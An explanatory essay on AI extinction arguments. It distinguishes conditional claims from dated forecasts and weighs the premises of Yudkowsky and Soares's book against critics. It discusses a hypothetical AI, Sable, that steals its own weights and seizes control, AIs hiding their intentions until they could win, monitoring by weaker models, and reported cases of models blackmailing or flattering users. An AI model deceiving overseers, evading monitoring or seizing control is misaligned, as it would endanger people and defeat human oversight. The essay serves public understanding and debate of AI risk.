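# Conditional extinction claims and dated extinction forecasts in writing about AI risk

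## Two kinds of claim about AI and human extinction

Writers who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause human extinction make two main kinds of claim. A conditional claim states what will follow if someone builds a certain kind of AI, without giving a date. A dated forecast says that extinction will happen, or has some probability of happening, before a given year. The two often appear together. NDTV's *Ex-Google Engineer Warns AI Could Kill Humanity In 10 Years*, a news story about the AI researcher Nate Soares, mentions his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is a conditional claim. It also quotes the dated forecast Soares gave when an interviewer asked about the odds that humans will be gone in ten years: "More than 50% that we don't have a decade".

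The "it" of the title is superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The title could be right about what such a system would do even if a forecast of extinction within a decade fails, for example because the engineering proves slow and no company builds one before 2050. The forecast could also come true even if the title is wrong and a superintelligence would leave some or all people alive. For example, a group of people could use a weaker AI to design and release a pathogen that nobody could stop. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) names two broad paths to catastrophe that worry experts: people turning powerful AI into a weapon, and people losing control of it, which is the path the book's title concerns.

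The comparison is slightly more complicated when a forecast gives a percentage. An estimate of "more than 50%" can be sensible even if everyone survives, just as a forecast of a 60% chance of rain can be sensible even if the day stays dry.

### Forms of the claim

Statements about AI and extinction mostly take one of four forms.

| Form | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional claim | Everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence with current methods. There is no date. | "If anyone builds it, everyone dies." |
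| Dated forecast | Extinction happens by a given calendar year, with or without a probability. | "There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036." |
| Event-relative forecast | Something happens within a set time after another event. | "Everyone dies within ten years of the first AI that can do all human work." |
| Bare possibility | Extinction could happen, perhaps by a certain date. There is no probability. | "AI could kill us by the end of the decade." |

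"Within a decade" counts as a date because a reader can add ten years to the day it was said. An event-relative forecast gives a time measured from another event, so a reader who wants a calendar year needs a separate estimate of when that event will occur.

A public argument in September 2026 included several of these forms within a day or so. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This is a bare possibility with a deadline but no probability, so even a chance of one in ten thousand would make it true. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade, which makes his statement a dated forecast. Coxon's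 deadline falls around 2030 and Hubinger's in 2036, although the story opens by placing the whole warning in "this decade".

Some statements mix the forms. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined the company's board. Christiano expects that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it "without more robust alignment", and adds that most people could then die. The first claim is conditional. The second is only a possibility and concerns most people rather than everyone, and neither claim has a date.

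Reporters tend to drop conditions when they shorten a quotation. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* begins with people in the industry warning that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. A few lines later it quotes Soares calling the death of literally everyone "the most likely outcome", which a reader could easily take as a forecast for the same decade. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, an essay from the same month, Soares says this is the most likely outcome if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI using anything remotely like current techniques.

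In that essay Soares also describes a weaker view that has become mainstream among AI researchers, "at least a 10% chance of human extinction if we rush to build superintelligence". This is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing assuming another is true. Hubinger's similar-looking figure has a deadline, so it also depends on whether anyone builds superintelligence in time. A researcher could believe the chance is exactly 10% if companies rush, feel sure that they will rush, and still put the chance of extinction by 2036 at only 5%, because they expect half of the risk to come after that year.

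The popular term p(doom) specifies neither a date nor a single outcome. Axios defines it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and notes that some people mean extinction by this while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Reports of the same person's estimate can also differ about the outcome. According to Axios, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. NDTV reports the same range as his estimate of the chance that AI takes over, and quotes him talking about takeover, which people could survive. Soares described the outcome to Scripps News as "the last human drawing the last breath", which can only mean extinction.

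### What the terms cover

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* limits its claim to superintelligence built with current methods, meaning the training of large neural networks whose inner workings their makers do not understand. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes how training sets these weights. They start out random, so the first outputs are useless. After each output, an automatic procedure changes each weight slightly, depending on whether that weight made the correct answer more or less probable. After billions of repetitions, the outputs become reliably intelligent.

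Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the numbers in a neural network, but not how the finished numbers produce the network's behavior. Soares said in Persuasion's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* that a programmer can usually trace unwanted behavior in ordinary software to a line of code and fix it, but that a trained network has no such line. If researchers built a superintelligence on principles they fully understood, the conditional claim would not apply to it.

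An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers intended, even if it isn't hostile to anyone. AI Frontiers gives the example of developers who want a helpful AI and train it using people's expressed approval of its outputs. If the AI then has more power over its surroundings than it had in training, it might find that it can do best by drugging people so that they express happiness. Alignment, the field in which Hubinger and Christiano work, is the attempt to prevent such mismatches.

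A dated forecast estimates a capability's arrival date, which is when it will first exist. Since nobody knows this date in advance, forecasters spread their probability over many years. The median is the date with a 50% chance of arrival before it, and the mode is the single most likely year. The two can differ. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 25% in 2027, and 15% in 2028, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2028, and the forecaster sees a 65% chance that superintelligence will not arrive by the end of 2027. A headline that reports only the mode will make the forecaster sound more confident about 2027 than they are.

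### The writers and their texts

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI behave as its makers intend. Soares, now MIRI's president, joined it from Google in 2014.

Their best-known statement before the book was by Yudkowsky alone. On 29 March 2023, an open letter called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky (2023) replied the same day in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for TIME magazine. He thought a six-month pause was better than none, but did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

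*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in September 2025 and was meant for people outside the field. In a July 2025 notice with the same title, MIRI called the book its "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public about AI". MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* gives one of the main goals as getting everyone to talk about the situation, not only policymakers and technical people. The book gives no date for the danger. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's companion site, separates "easy calls" from "hard calls" and counts the timing of dangerous AI among the hard ones. Soares's estimate for the coming decade, from an interview in autumn 2026, therefore adds to the claim in the book's title.

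The AI Futures Project, a small research group funded by donations and grants, studies the subject by forecasting. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a 2021 blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like", which predicted the next five years of AI in some detail. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, much of the post held up well, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later, and the promised sequel was delayed until he broke with the company in 2024 and started the project to produce it. His co-authors are Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's leaderboard; Romeo Dean; Thomas Larsen, who previously did safety research at MIRI; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text in a livelier style.

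The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 3 April 2025. It tells a detailed story in which AI systems speed up AI research and soon reach superintelligence. Such a story is a scenario, meaning that it describes one possible future, which its writers need not think more likely than not. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to think through, even if a particular one is unlikely. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, hoped that the scenario would make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible, or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed.

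The year in the title of "AI 2027" is a date for the arrival of advanced AI, though it is easy to misread as a forecast of human extinction. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the authors' median date for artificial general intelligence, the forerunner of superintelligence, is somewhat later than the scenario shows, and that the scenario depicts "something like our mode". According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's own median for the takeoff in AI research had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, while 2027 remained his most likely single year. The same post's claim about extinction is more guarded and is conditional: if AI is misaligned, it could move against humans as early as 2030. The probabilities that the AI Futures Project now displays on its home page are also for an arrival date, the date at which AI fully automates software engineering.

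### Four cases

Whether the conditional claim is true is a separate question from when superintelligence will arrive. If nobody halts development, superintelligence eventually comes from current methods, and nothing else kills everyone first, there are four possible outcomes, because the claim may be true or false and superintelligence may arrive soon or later. Here "halt" means a deliberate stop or large slowdown by law, treaty or agreement between companies, and "soon" means within ten years.

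| | Superintelligence soon | Superintelligence late |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional claim true** | Everyone dies, within the decade or some time after it. | Humanity outlives the decade. Everyone dies later, after someone builds superintelligence. |
| **Conditional claim false** | Superintelligence exists within the decade, and some or all people survive it. | The decade passes without superintelligence. Some or all people survive its later arrival. |

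The words "some time after it" allow for a lag between the building of superintelligence and the death of the last human. If a company built superintelligence in 2035 and the last person died in 2038, the conditional claim would be true and superintelligence would have come soon, but a forecast of extinction by 2036 would have failed. *AI 2027* includes such a lag. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, superintelligence arrives by early 2028, but a misaligned AI would wait until it had automated enough of the economy to survive without people.

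The conditional claim is false if even a few people survive, so the bottom row includes worlds where AI has permanently taken control or killed most of the population. In both rows of the right-hand column, people are still alive in 2036 and there is no superintelligence, so they could not tell from their survival which row they were in.

A halt to the development of superintelligence would change the top row most. If the halt holds, superintelligence is never built and so kills nobody. The conditional claim is unaffected, because it concerns what would happen if superintelligence were built. AI Frontiers reports that Yudkowsky and Soares chose the "if" in their title deliberately and use the last part of the book to describe how humanity could stop in time. Even with the estimate of more than 50%, Soares does not consider extinction inevitable and wants limits on scaling up AI, according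 to Mint's *‘I don't save for retirement now’*. Anyone who estimates the probability of extinction by 2036 has to judge how likely such limits are, but the conditional claim doesn't require that judgment.

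## What "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" asserts

### The wording in 2023 and 2025

Yudkowsky has put the conditional claim to a general audience twice, in slightly different words. In his March 2023 TIME essay, he wrote that many researchers, himself included, think that if someone builds an AI far smarter than people in anything like "the current circumstances", the "most likely result" is the death of "literally everyone on Earth". His book with Soares says that if any company or group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". MIRI reproduces that sentence on the book's website.

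"Most likely result" is weaker than "will die". An outcome with a probability of only 40% can be the most likely one if every alternative is less likely. Yudkowsky clearly meant more than that, since he calls everyone's death "the obvious thing that would happen" in the next sentence and drops the qualifier later in the essay.

The book qualifies the claim in its title. It calls the lethal outcome the "default", and *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on its companion site, says that the title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". The page compares the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of the same argument for policymakers, reports that MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if there is no aggressive policy response soon. If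 superintelligence is the only likely cause, that figure is the chance that someone builds it multiplied by the chance that everyone then dies, so both must also be above 90%.

The essay and the book therefore make claims of similar strength, but under different conditions. The essay's "circumstances" could include laws, competition between companies and the quality of their security, while the book mentions only techniques and understanding. If an international project built a superintelligence in 2030 under strict supervision, using the same kind of training as today, a reader could argue that the TIME sentence doesn't apply because the circumstances have changed, but the book's sentence would still apply.

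### Three readings of "if"

The word "if" can express at least three different claims, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge what would make the title true.

Logicians call the simplest one the material conditional. On this reading, "if A, then B" is false only when A happens and B does not. In a world where nobody ever builds superintelligence, the book's title is then automatically true, but so is "if anyone builds it, everyone becomes immortal". The probability that the material conditional is true is

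1 − P(built) × (1 − P(everyone dies, given that it is built)).

A skeptic might see a 10% chance that anyone ever builds superintelligence with current methods, and a 5% chance that everyone dies if someone does. The formula then gives the title a 90.5% chance of being true (1 − 0.10 × 0.95), even though the skeptic puts the chance of extinction from superintelligence at 0.5%. The material reading is useless as a warning, because a person can accept it just by doubting that the technology will arrive.

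The title can also express a conditional probability, the chance that everyone dies given that someone has built superintelligence with current methods. A bettor would use this reading, with the bet called off if nobody builds superintelligence. The skeptic's doubts about whether anyone will build it then no longer matter, and only the 5% counts.

A counterfactual reading concerns what would happen if someone built superintelligence while the rest of the world stayed as it is. This usually gives a similar answer to the conditional probability, but the two can differ. If cautious companies would build superintelligence only after solving alignment, news that one of them had built it would be evidence that the problem had been solved. The probability of death given that someone builds it would then be low, even though building it today would kill everyone. The book's limiting clauses remove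 most of this difference by excluding cases in which the builders first learned much more than anyone knows now.

Yudkowsky and Soares need the counterfactual reading because they want readers to prevent an action, so they have to say what it would cause. The comparison with poison fits this reading, since a friend who puts the vial down has not shown whether the warning was true. Given their disclaimer about certainty, the claim is that if someone built superintelligence with roughly today's techniques and understanding, everyone would very probably die.

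### Hard cases for the wording

A company that builds superintelligence in 2027 by scaling up today's models would meet every condition of the claim. If people survive, the unqualified version is false, and their survival is strong evidence against the version with "very probably".

The claim does not cover a superintelligence that someone builds in 2045 by a method its makers understand well. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the companion site, says that with enough understanding, and the ability to craft an AI carefully, people should eventually be able to build one that is motivated to do what they mean. It is less clear whether the claim applies if engineers in 2045 still train large neural networks but have learned to read them. The book's sentence makes both techniques and understanding conditions of the claim, so it arguably no longer applies once the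 understanding has changed. MIRI's policy document has "current technical understanding or methods", and on a literal reading of that "or", old methods alone are enough for the claim to apply. The document also says that the prospects would be grim even with effective tools for seeing inside a network, which suggests that the broader version is closer to what the authors believe.

If nobody ever builds superintelligence, a bet on the conditional probability is void. The claim that everyone would have died if someone had built it may still be true or false, just as an untouched vial either contains poison or does not, but no one will see the result.

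The claim would be false if humans were kept alive in captivity, however bad their lives were. On the companion site, the authors consider several outcomes of this kind, such as an AI that preserves a version of humanity "edited to be more palatable to it", or one that copies people's brains into a simulation. They think all of these are unlikely and would be catastrophes. Whether the simulation counts as everyone dying depends on whether a person survives as a digital copy.

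Everyone alive when superintelligence is built would be dead two hundred years later anyway, so "everyone dies" in the title has to mean that the AI causes human extinction. The book's sentence has no deadline, so extinction two centuries later would be compatible with it if the AI was the cause. That delay would not be compatible with the TIME essay, in which Yudkowsky expects everyone to die "shortly thereafter". It would also fit poorly with the argument behind the claim. MIRI expects that an AI rapidly building self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months, so a delay of two hundred years would suggest that something in the reasoning was wrong.

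### What "current" refers to, and who decides

What "current" refers to depends on when someone says it. In March 2023 it meant the methods behind GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to predict text and then adjusted using people's ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback). By the time the book came out in September 2025, companies were also using reinforcement learning to make models work through a problem at length before answering. MIRI says that OpenAI's o1, an early model of this type, pursued tasks more tenaciously than its predecessors. In late 2026, AI systems also write much of the code that companies use to develop the next generation. Soares was still writing about "current techniques" that autumn.

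The word "remotely" makes the claim broad enough to cover most of these changes. In all three years companies trained large neural networks whose inner workings they did not understand, and adding a different kind of training does not change that. It is less clear whether the claim applies if an AI system invents a completely new way of building AI. The technique would not be current, but if no human understood it, the clause about understanding would presumably still apply.

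None of the texts specifies who decides when the limits no longer hold. MIRI wants development to stop at least until "a scientific consensus exists that we can do so without destroying ourselves". It does not say whose agreement would count, and it argues in the same document that too few experts can tell a safe proposal from a lethal one. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for the national security publication Lawfare, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares go further online and claim that humans can't judge which proposed solutions to alignment are right. If so, a consensus could be wrong without anyone knowing. The wording also doesn't settle whether a new method falls outside the warning. A company would have commercial reasons to say that its method did, and critics could always answer that the method was still remotely like the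 old ones.

### The premises

The argument for the claim has five main premises. The truth of some does not depend on the date, while others describe the current state of AI engineering and could stop being true.

| Premise | Timeless or time-bound |
|---|---|
| Engineers grow AIs and do not design them. | Time-bound. It describes how companies build AI now. |
| Training does not reliably produce the goals that the trainers intend. | Time-bound. Better methods or theories could change it. |
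| Most of the goals an AI could end up with leave no room for humans. | Timeless. It concerns goals and resources in general. |
| A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. | Mostly timeless, though people can improve their defenses. |
| Alignment has to work on the first try. | Timeless as to the need for a first try. Time-bound as to whether engineers are ready for it. |

The claim needs its limiting clauses because its premises are time-bound. Without those clauses, it would cover every superintelligence that anyone could ever build.

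### Engineers grow AIs and do not design them

An automatic procedure sets the weights of a neural network, so nobody can look up what the network is trying to do. The book compares engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but can't read its future behavior in its DNA. People in the industry largely agree. MIRI quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote in June 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work".

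Few critics reject this premise outright. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, writes in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that the line between growing and crafting is blurrier than the book suggests, since in a sense people also "grow" other complex systems.

In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier makes the more damaging point that the argument may not need the premise. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected people to write AIs by hand, and he had already concluded that such AIs would end up with strange values that nobody could control. He argued then that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically while it improved itself into a superintelligence. If that is right, Collier argues, it makes no difference how engineers built the initial, weaker system.

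Collier expects the authors to answer that the basic dynamics of superintelligence don't depend on any particular architecture. Their companion site contains a better answer. They think careful design might work one day, but they call an AI that robustly does what we mean "a pipe dream" if it has to come from networks that engineers grow. On this view careful design is necessary for safety but not sufficient, so someone could consistently be pessimistic about hand-written AI in 2006 and about neural networks now. But then the book's claim depends mostly on its clause about understanding, and the chapter on how companies grow today's AIs explains less of the danger than a reader might think.

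### Training does not reliably produce the intended goals

This premise assumes that a superintelligence will have goals. MIRI uses the word in a minimal sense, in which the chess program Stockfish has the goal of winning. Stockfish keeps choosing moves that lead toward a win and makes a new plan whenever its opponent blocks the old one. An AI needs the same persistence to finish long, difficult projects, and companies train for it because it is useful.

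Researchers divide the problem of giving an AI the right goals into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue. Inner alignment means getting the chosen goal into the system, which MIRI considers the more basic difficulty. MIRI supports this view mainly with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favored only the spread of genes, but it produced humans who want sweet and fatty food. These tastes were a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, training might give an AI goals that match the intended ones during training but diverge from them once the AI has more options.

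In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue that the analogy between natural selection and AI training is a bad one. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. They consider it closer to how a brain learns, where results are much more predictable. For example, someone who grows up in a culture that considers lending at interest immoral will very likely consider it immoral too.

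Critics also dispute the evidence from existing systems. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists cases such as a model that resorted to blackmail in a test, a chatbot that praised Hitler and another that flattered its users, and presents them as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviors are all rare and recognizably human. Collier agrees, and adds that the most capable systems learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking.

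Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behavior is weak evidence about a model's goals, because its makers kept training it until it behaved that way. Many different goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role, and they think most of those goals would turn out badly if it pursued them with great power. Barnett and colleagues say one could make the same argument about a coworker who brings cookies to the office, since the coworker might in principle be planning to poison everyone. They conclude that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable.

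The objection weakens the analogy with evolution, which can no longer show on its own that training will miss its target. But the lending example shows only that upbringing predicts what people value among others who share those values, not what they would do with power over everyone else. A human-like AI wouldn't necessarily be safe either. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous to people with different preferences.

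### Most goals leave no room for humans

MIRI gives three reasons why an AI with goals unrelated to people would probably kill them, even without hating them. It could use the matter and energy in land, sunlight, food and human bodies for something else. People could threaten it, if only by building a rival superintelligence. And its industry could heat or pollute the planet until nothing could live there. Trade would not protect people for long either, just as working for humans did not protect horses once cars did the work better and many horses were sent to glue factories.

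One objection is that horses still exist. Soares responds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the remaining horses are alive because some humans like having them around. An AI that liked having humans around would spare them too, but he sees no sign that anyone is on track to build one. A more modest objection is that a superintelligence might only have to care about people a tiny bit to keep a few of them alive, because doing so would use almost none of its resources.

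On the companion site, the authors consider an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". They doubt that this would go well, because each small preference would interact with all the others. The AI might grant any wish, including a wish to destroy humanity. It might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. It might give people a small habitable world and fulfill their cruel desires as well as their kind ones.

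These examples support a slightly different conclusion from the one in the title. In several of them, people go on living under the control of something that misunderstands them. The examples are reasons to think that a slightly caring AI would not produce a good future, which is the question the book mostly addresses there. Whether anyone would survive is a separate question. Collier finds some of the book's replies on this subject good and others less convincing. The difference between "everyone dies" and "everyone loses control of the future" matters more for this premise than for the other four.

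### A superintelligence would win

The book compares a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. As a minimum estimate of a superintelligence's abilities, MIRI describes a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people, doing about two centuries' worth of thinking each week. Experiments would slow them down, because chemical reactions would still take as long as they do now. MIRI answers that such minds would plan as the designers of space probes do, with a great deal of calculation and few tests. They could also prepare several takeover plans at once, and only one would have to work.

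Kraus objects that intelligence is not power. Three chapters of the book tell the story of Sable, an AI that steals its own weights, gains access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic and invents microscopic self-replicating factories. Kraus reads the story as a series of opportunities to stop Sable. Companies could guard the weights better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could check everything a more powerful AI writes for signs of malice. By the time a full superintelligence appears, there could also be billions of other capable AIs that would not want a single system to take control. The authors reply that nobody would know how to keep those AIs on humanity's side, and that they might cooperate with each other instead. Kraus thinks imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent this.

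The strength of the objection depends on how capable the AI is. Good security might well be enough to stop a system only moderately better than people. But the book's claim is about a full superintelligence, a term that implies great skill at strategy and persuasion, so the premise already includes some of what the AI would need to win. Barak rejects much of the book but accepts that if AI models were deeply integrated into the world's infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, the damage could quite possibly reach extinction. He mainly disagrees about whether people would see it coming.

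### Alignment has to work on the first try

The book calls the gap between "before" and "after" the central difficulty. Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After, it must never try to kill everyone, "because it would succeed". Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it on the first try. The book compares this to building space probes, whose defects may appear only after launch, running nuclear reactors, which can go out of control faster than their operators can react, and securing computer systems against an opponent who searches for the one case the defenders forgot.

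Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between AIs that people can simply switch off and AIs that can take over the world. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a simple tool, but it can't take over the world. They argue that AIs will also pass through a long middle range in which they can resist control in some situations but not others, and that people will be able to find and correct problems during that time. They say this already works at OpenAI, whose models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it in the next version.

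Collier thinks the "one try" premise depends on a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it. The book covers that idea in two sentences and does not defend it. In response to an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, but Collier was not persuaded.

The book's online supplement illustrates Yudkowsky's case with an example that a participant quoted in the discussion below Barak's post. Suppose you are thinking of making your coworker Bob the dictator of your country, and you test him by first making him mock dictator of your town. If Bob behaves well, you have learned little, because he knew the townspeople could still overpower him. An AI that cannot win a conflict has a similar reason to behave. Once it can win, it faces a choice that it has never really faced in a test, whether it took two weeks or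 twenty years to get there.

Barak answers that there would be many generations of Bobs, which would begin with an intern's work, go on to manage teams, and perhaps run a real town and then a province. For the danger to come as a surprise, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He finds this very unlikely and expects larger and larger failures, so that humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all". Other participants replied that a patient AI would have no reason to reveal itself early, and that people can only find out whether their improved monitoring catches a real attempt once an AI is able to make one. Another commenter took a middle position and argued that a new environment does not by itself show that a method will fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

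The premise contains two claims, and the critics have a good case against only the second. The first is that there will be a first real test. This is close to true by definition, because any AI that could defeat humanity must have some earliest time at which it could, even if progress is gradual. The second is that engineers would fail that test, which is an empirical judgment. Gradual progress matters here, because it makes the last rehearsal more like the real test and leaves more time to prepare. The authors' great confidence depends on this second claim, and the example of Bob shows only that the test would be hard.

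### What happens before the first superhuman system

Kraus also asks what the world will do before anyone builds a superhuman AI. In the book's story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, on the day its training ends, but its makers do no real safety testing, no meaningful regulation exists, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus found these assumptions unrealistic for 2025 and even less plausible for a later world with AI at Sable's level. He also mentions that AI companies already have to comply with laws such as the EU's AI Act, though such laws may not stop a system like Sable.

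Kraus expects visible disruptions on the way to superintelligence, such as job losses, autonomous weapons and perhaps acts of bioterrorism, any of which could alarm the public and lead governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", which Kraus calls a sweeping statement that would need its own book. He also suggests using each generation of AI to help align the next. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to find real solutions would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus considers it hard to rule out an AI that is capable enough to help and still safe enough to use.

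Much of this affects whether anyone will meet the claim's conditions more than what happens if someone does. A treaty that stopped development would not change what would happen if someone built a superintelligence under those conditions, and the claim does not cover systems that engineers had come to understand with the help of AI. But a company could add better security and monitoring while its training methods and its understanding of neural networks stayed roughly as they are. If such precautions were enough to let people survive a superintelligence built this way, the book's claim would be false.

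## Timing in the TIME essay and the book

The book's central claim has no date. The predicted result is the same whether a company meets the claim's conditions in 2027 or in 2060. In the introduction, Yudkowsky and Soares ask what happens "if superintelligence gets built anytime soon", but "soon" there mostly stands for today's techniques and understanding, which may have changed in thirty years. In the same passage, they write that they don't know when the world will end if nothing changes, "nor even whether we have ten years left". Both have given dates or probabilities elsewhere, though.

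### Easy calls and hard calls

The book's introduction and its online supplement, *Resources for Introduction*, share the title "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". An easy call is a prediction that people can make confidently without knowing most of the details. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, considers this one of the book's strong passages and quotes its example of a lottery ticket. Nobody knows which numbers will win tomorrow, but it is safe to predict that a particular ticket won't win the jackpot. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the result of building superintelligence an easy call and its date a hard one.

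The main historical example is Leo Szilard, the first person to predict nuclear chain reactions. He wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939. If Anyone Builds It, the book's companion site, points out that he could not have added that the first weapon would be ready for testing in six years, useful as that would have been. It was also hard to predict when powered flight would arrive. The New York Times suggested in 1903 that it might take one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew about two months later.

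Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, explains why the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is much easier to predict than its date. The date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. But available computing power keeps rising, and the amount needed keeps falling as knowledge accumulates, so at some point there will be enough to build AGI.

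If available computing power doubles every two years while the amount needed halves, the gap between them shrinks by a factor of four every two years. If today's computers are 16 times too weak, the gap would close in four years. If they are a million times too weak, it would take twenty. Someone who doesn't know the size of the gap can therefore be sure that it is closing without being able to say when it will close.

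The example also suggests that not knowing the size of the gap might not matter much, since the two guesses differ by a factor of more than 60,000 but the dates are only sixteen years apart. In Yudkowsky's essay, a dialogue, an imaginary Hans Moravec makes a similar argument. The real Moravec, a roboticist, predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010, and the imaginary one says that even a thousandfold error would move that date by only ten years. Yudkowsky answers that nobody can graph the growth of knowledge either, so the speed at which the gap closes is also unknown. Strong AI had not arrived by 2020, so the prediction was wrong even with the extra ten years.

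### The evidence that forecasters miss

The companion site cites several recent forecasts to support its caution. In 2021, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049, 28 years away. In 2022 their estimate was 2037, and in 2023 it was 2033, ten years away. If Anyone Builds It also mentions superforecasters, people who consistently win forecasting tournaments. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems did so in July 2025.

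The Olympiad forecast is the better evidence of error because the event has happened. The three Metaculus dates are all still in the future, so nobody can say yet which was closest. A large group of forecasters changed its estimate by sixteen years within two years, which is a good reason not to plan around any one of those dates, but the next change may not be in the same direction.

The companion site's examples are nearly all of people who expected progress to be slower than it was. Moravec and the young Yudkowsky mistakenly expected it to be faster. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky writes that two years before a big invention, people often say it is fifty years away, while others have been saying for nearly fifty years that it is two years away. That is a better argument that the date is a hard call, because it gives no reason to expect errors in one direction more than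 the other.

### Passages about time in the TIME essay

The TIME essay gives no year for superintelligence. Yudkowsky writes that "we definitely can't calculate in advance what happens when", and that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. But several passages suggest that he expected superintelligence soon.

He writes that it took more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman intelligence safe "could very reasonably take at least half that long". By that estimate, serious work begun in 2023 would have lasted until at least 2053. This estimate of preparation time is alarming only to someone who expects superintelligence to arrive before the work is done. He clearly assumes that it will, but doesn't say how likely that is.

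Near the end he writes that "we are not on track to be significantly readier in the foreseeable future". This sentence is also about preparation, and it could be true even if superintelligence were a century away. The same goes for his statement that progress in AI capabilities is far ahead of progress in alignment, because capabilities could be far ahead whether or not superintelligence is near.

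The remarks about children come closest to giving a date. On the day GPT-4's results on standardized tests came out, a girl named Nina lost a tooth, and Yudkowsky's partner wrote to him about how fast everything was going. He writes that people who follow AI closely now talk about their grief at such moments, because they expect that the child won't live to be an adult. Children usually lose their first tooth at about six, so a six-year-old in 2023 would be an adult around 2035. The passage expresses a fear and gives no probability, but it seems unlikely that Yudkowsky would have written it if he didn't expect superintelligence until 2060.

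Yudkowsky's other remarks about children are less specific about timing. He warns policymakers that if they carry on as usual, "their own kids are going to die too". A ten-year-old in 2023 will be 67 in 2080, so that warning could come true even if superintelligence took another half century to arrive.

### The argument for halting without a date

The essay and the companion site together contain an argument for stopping AI development now that doesn't need a date:

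1. If anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone dies.
2. Nobody can know when someone will be able to build it.
3. People may get no clear warning before it is too late to stop.
4. Learning how to build it safely would take decades.

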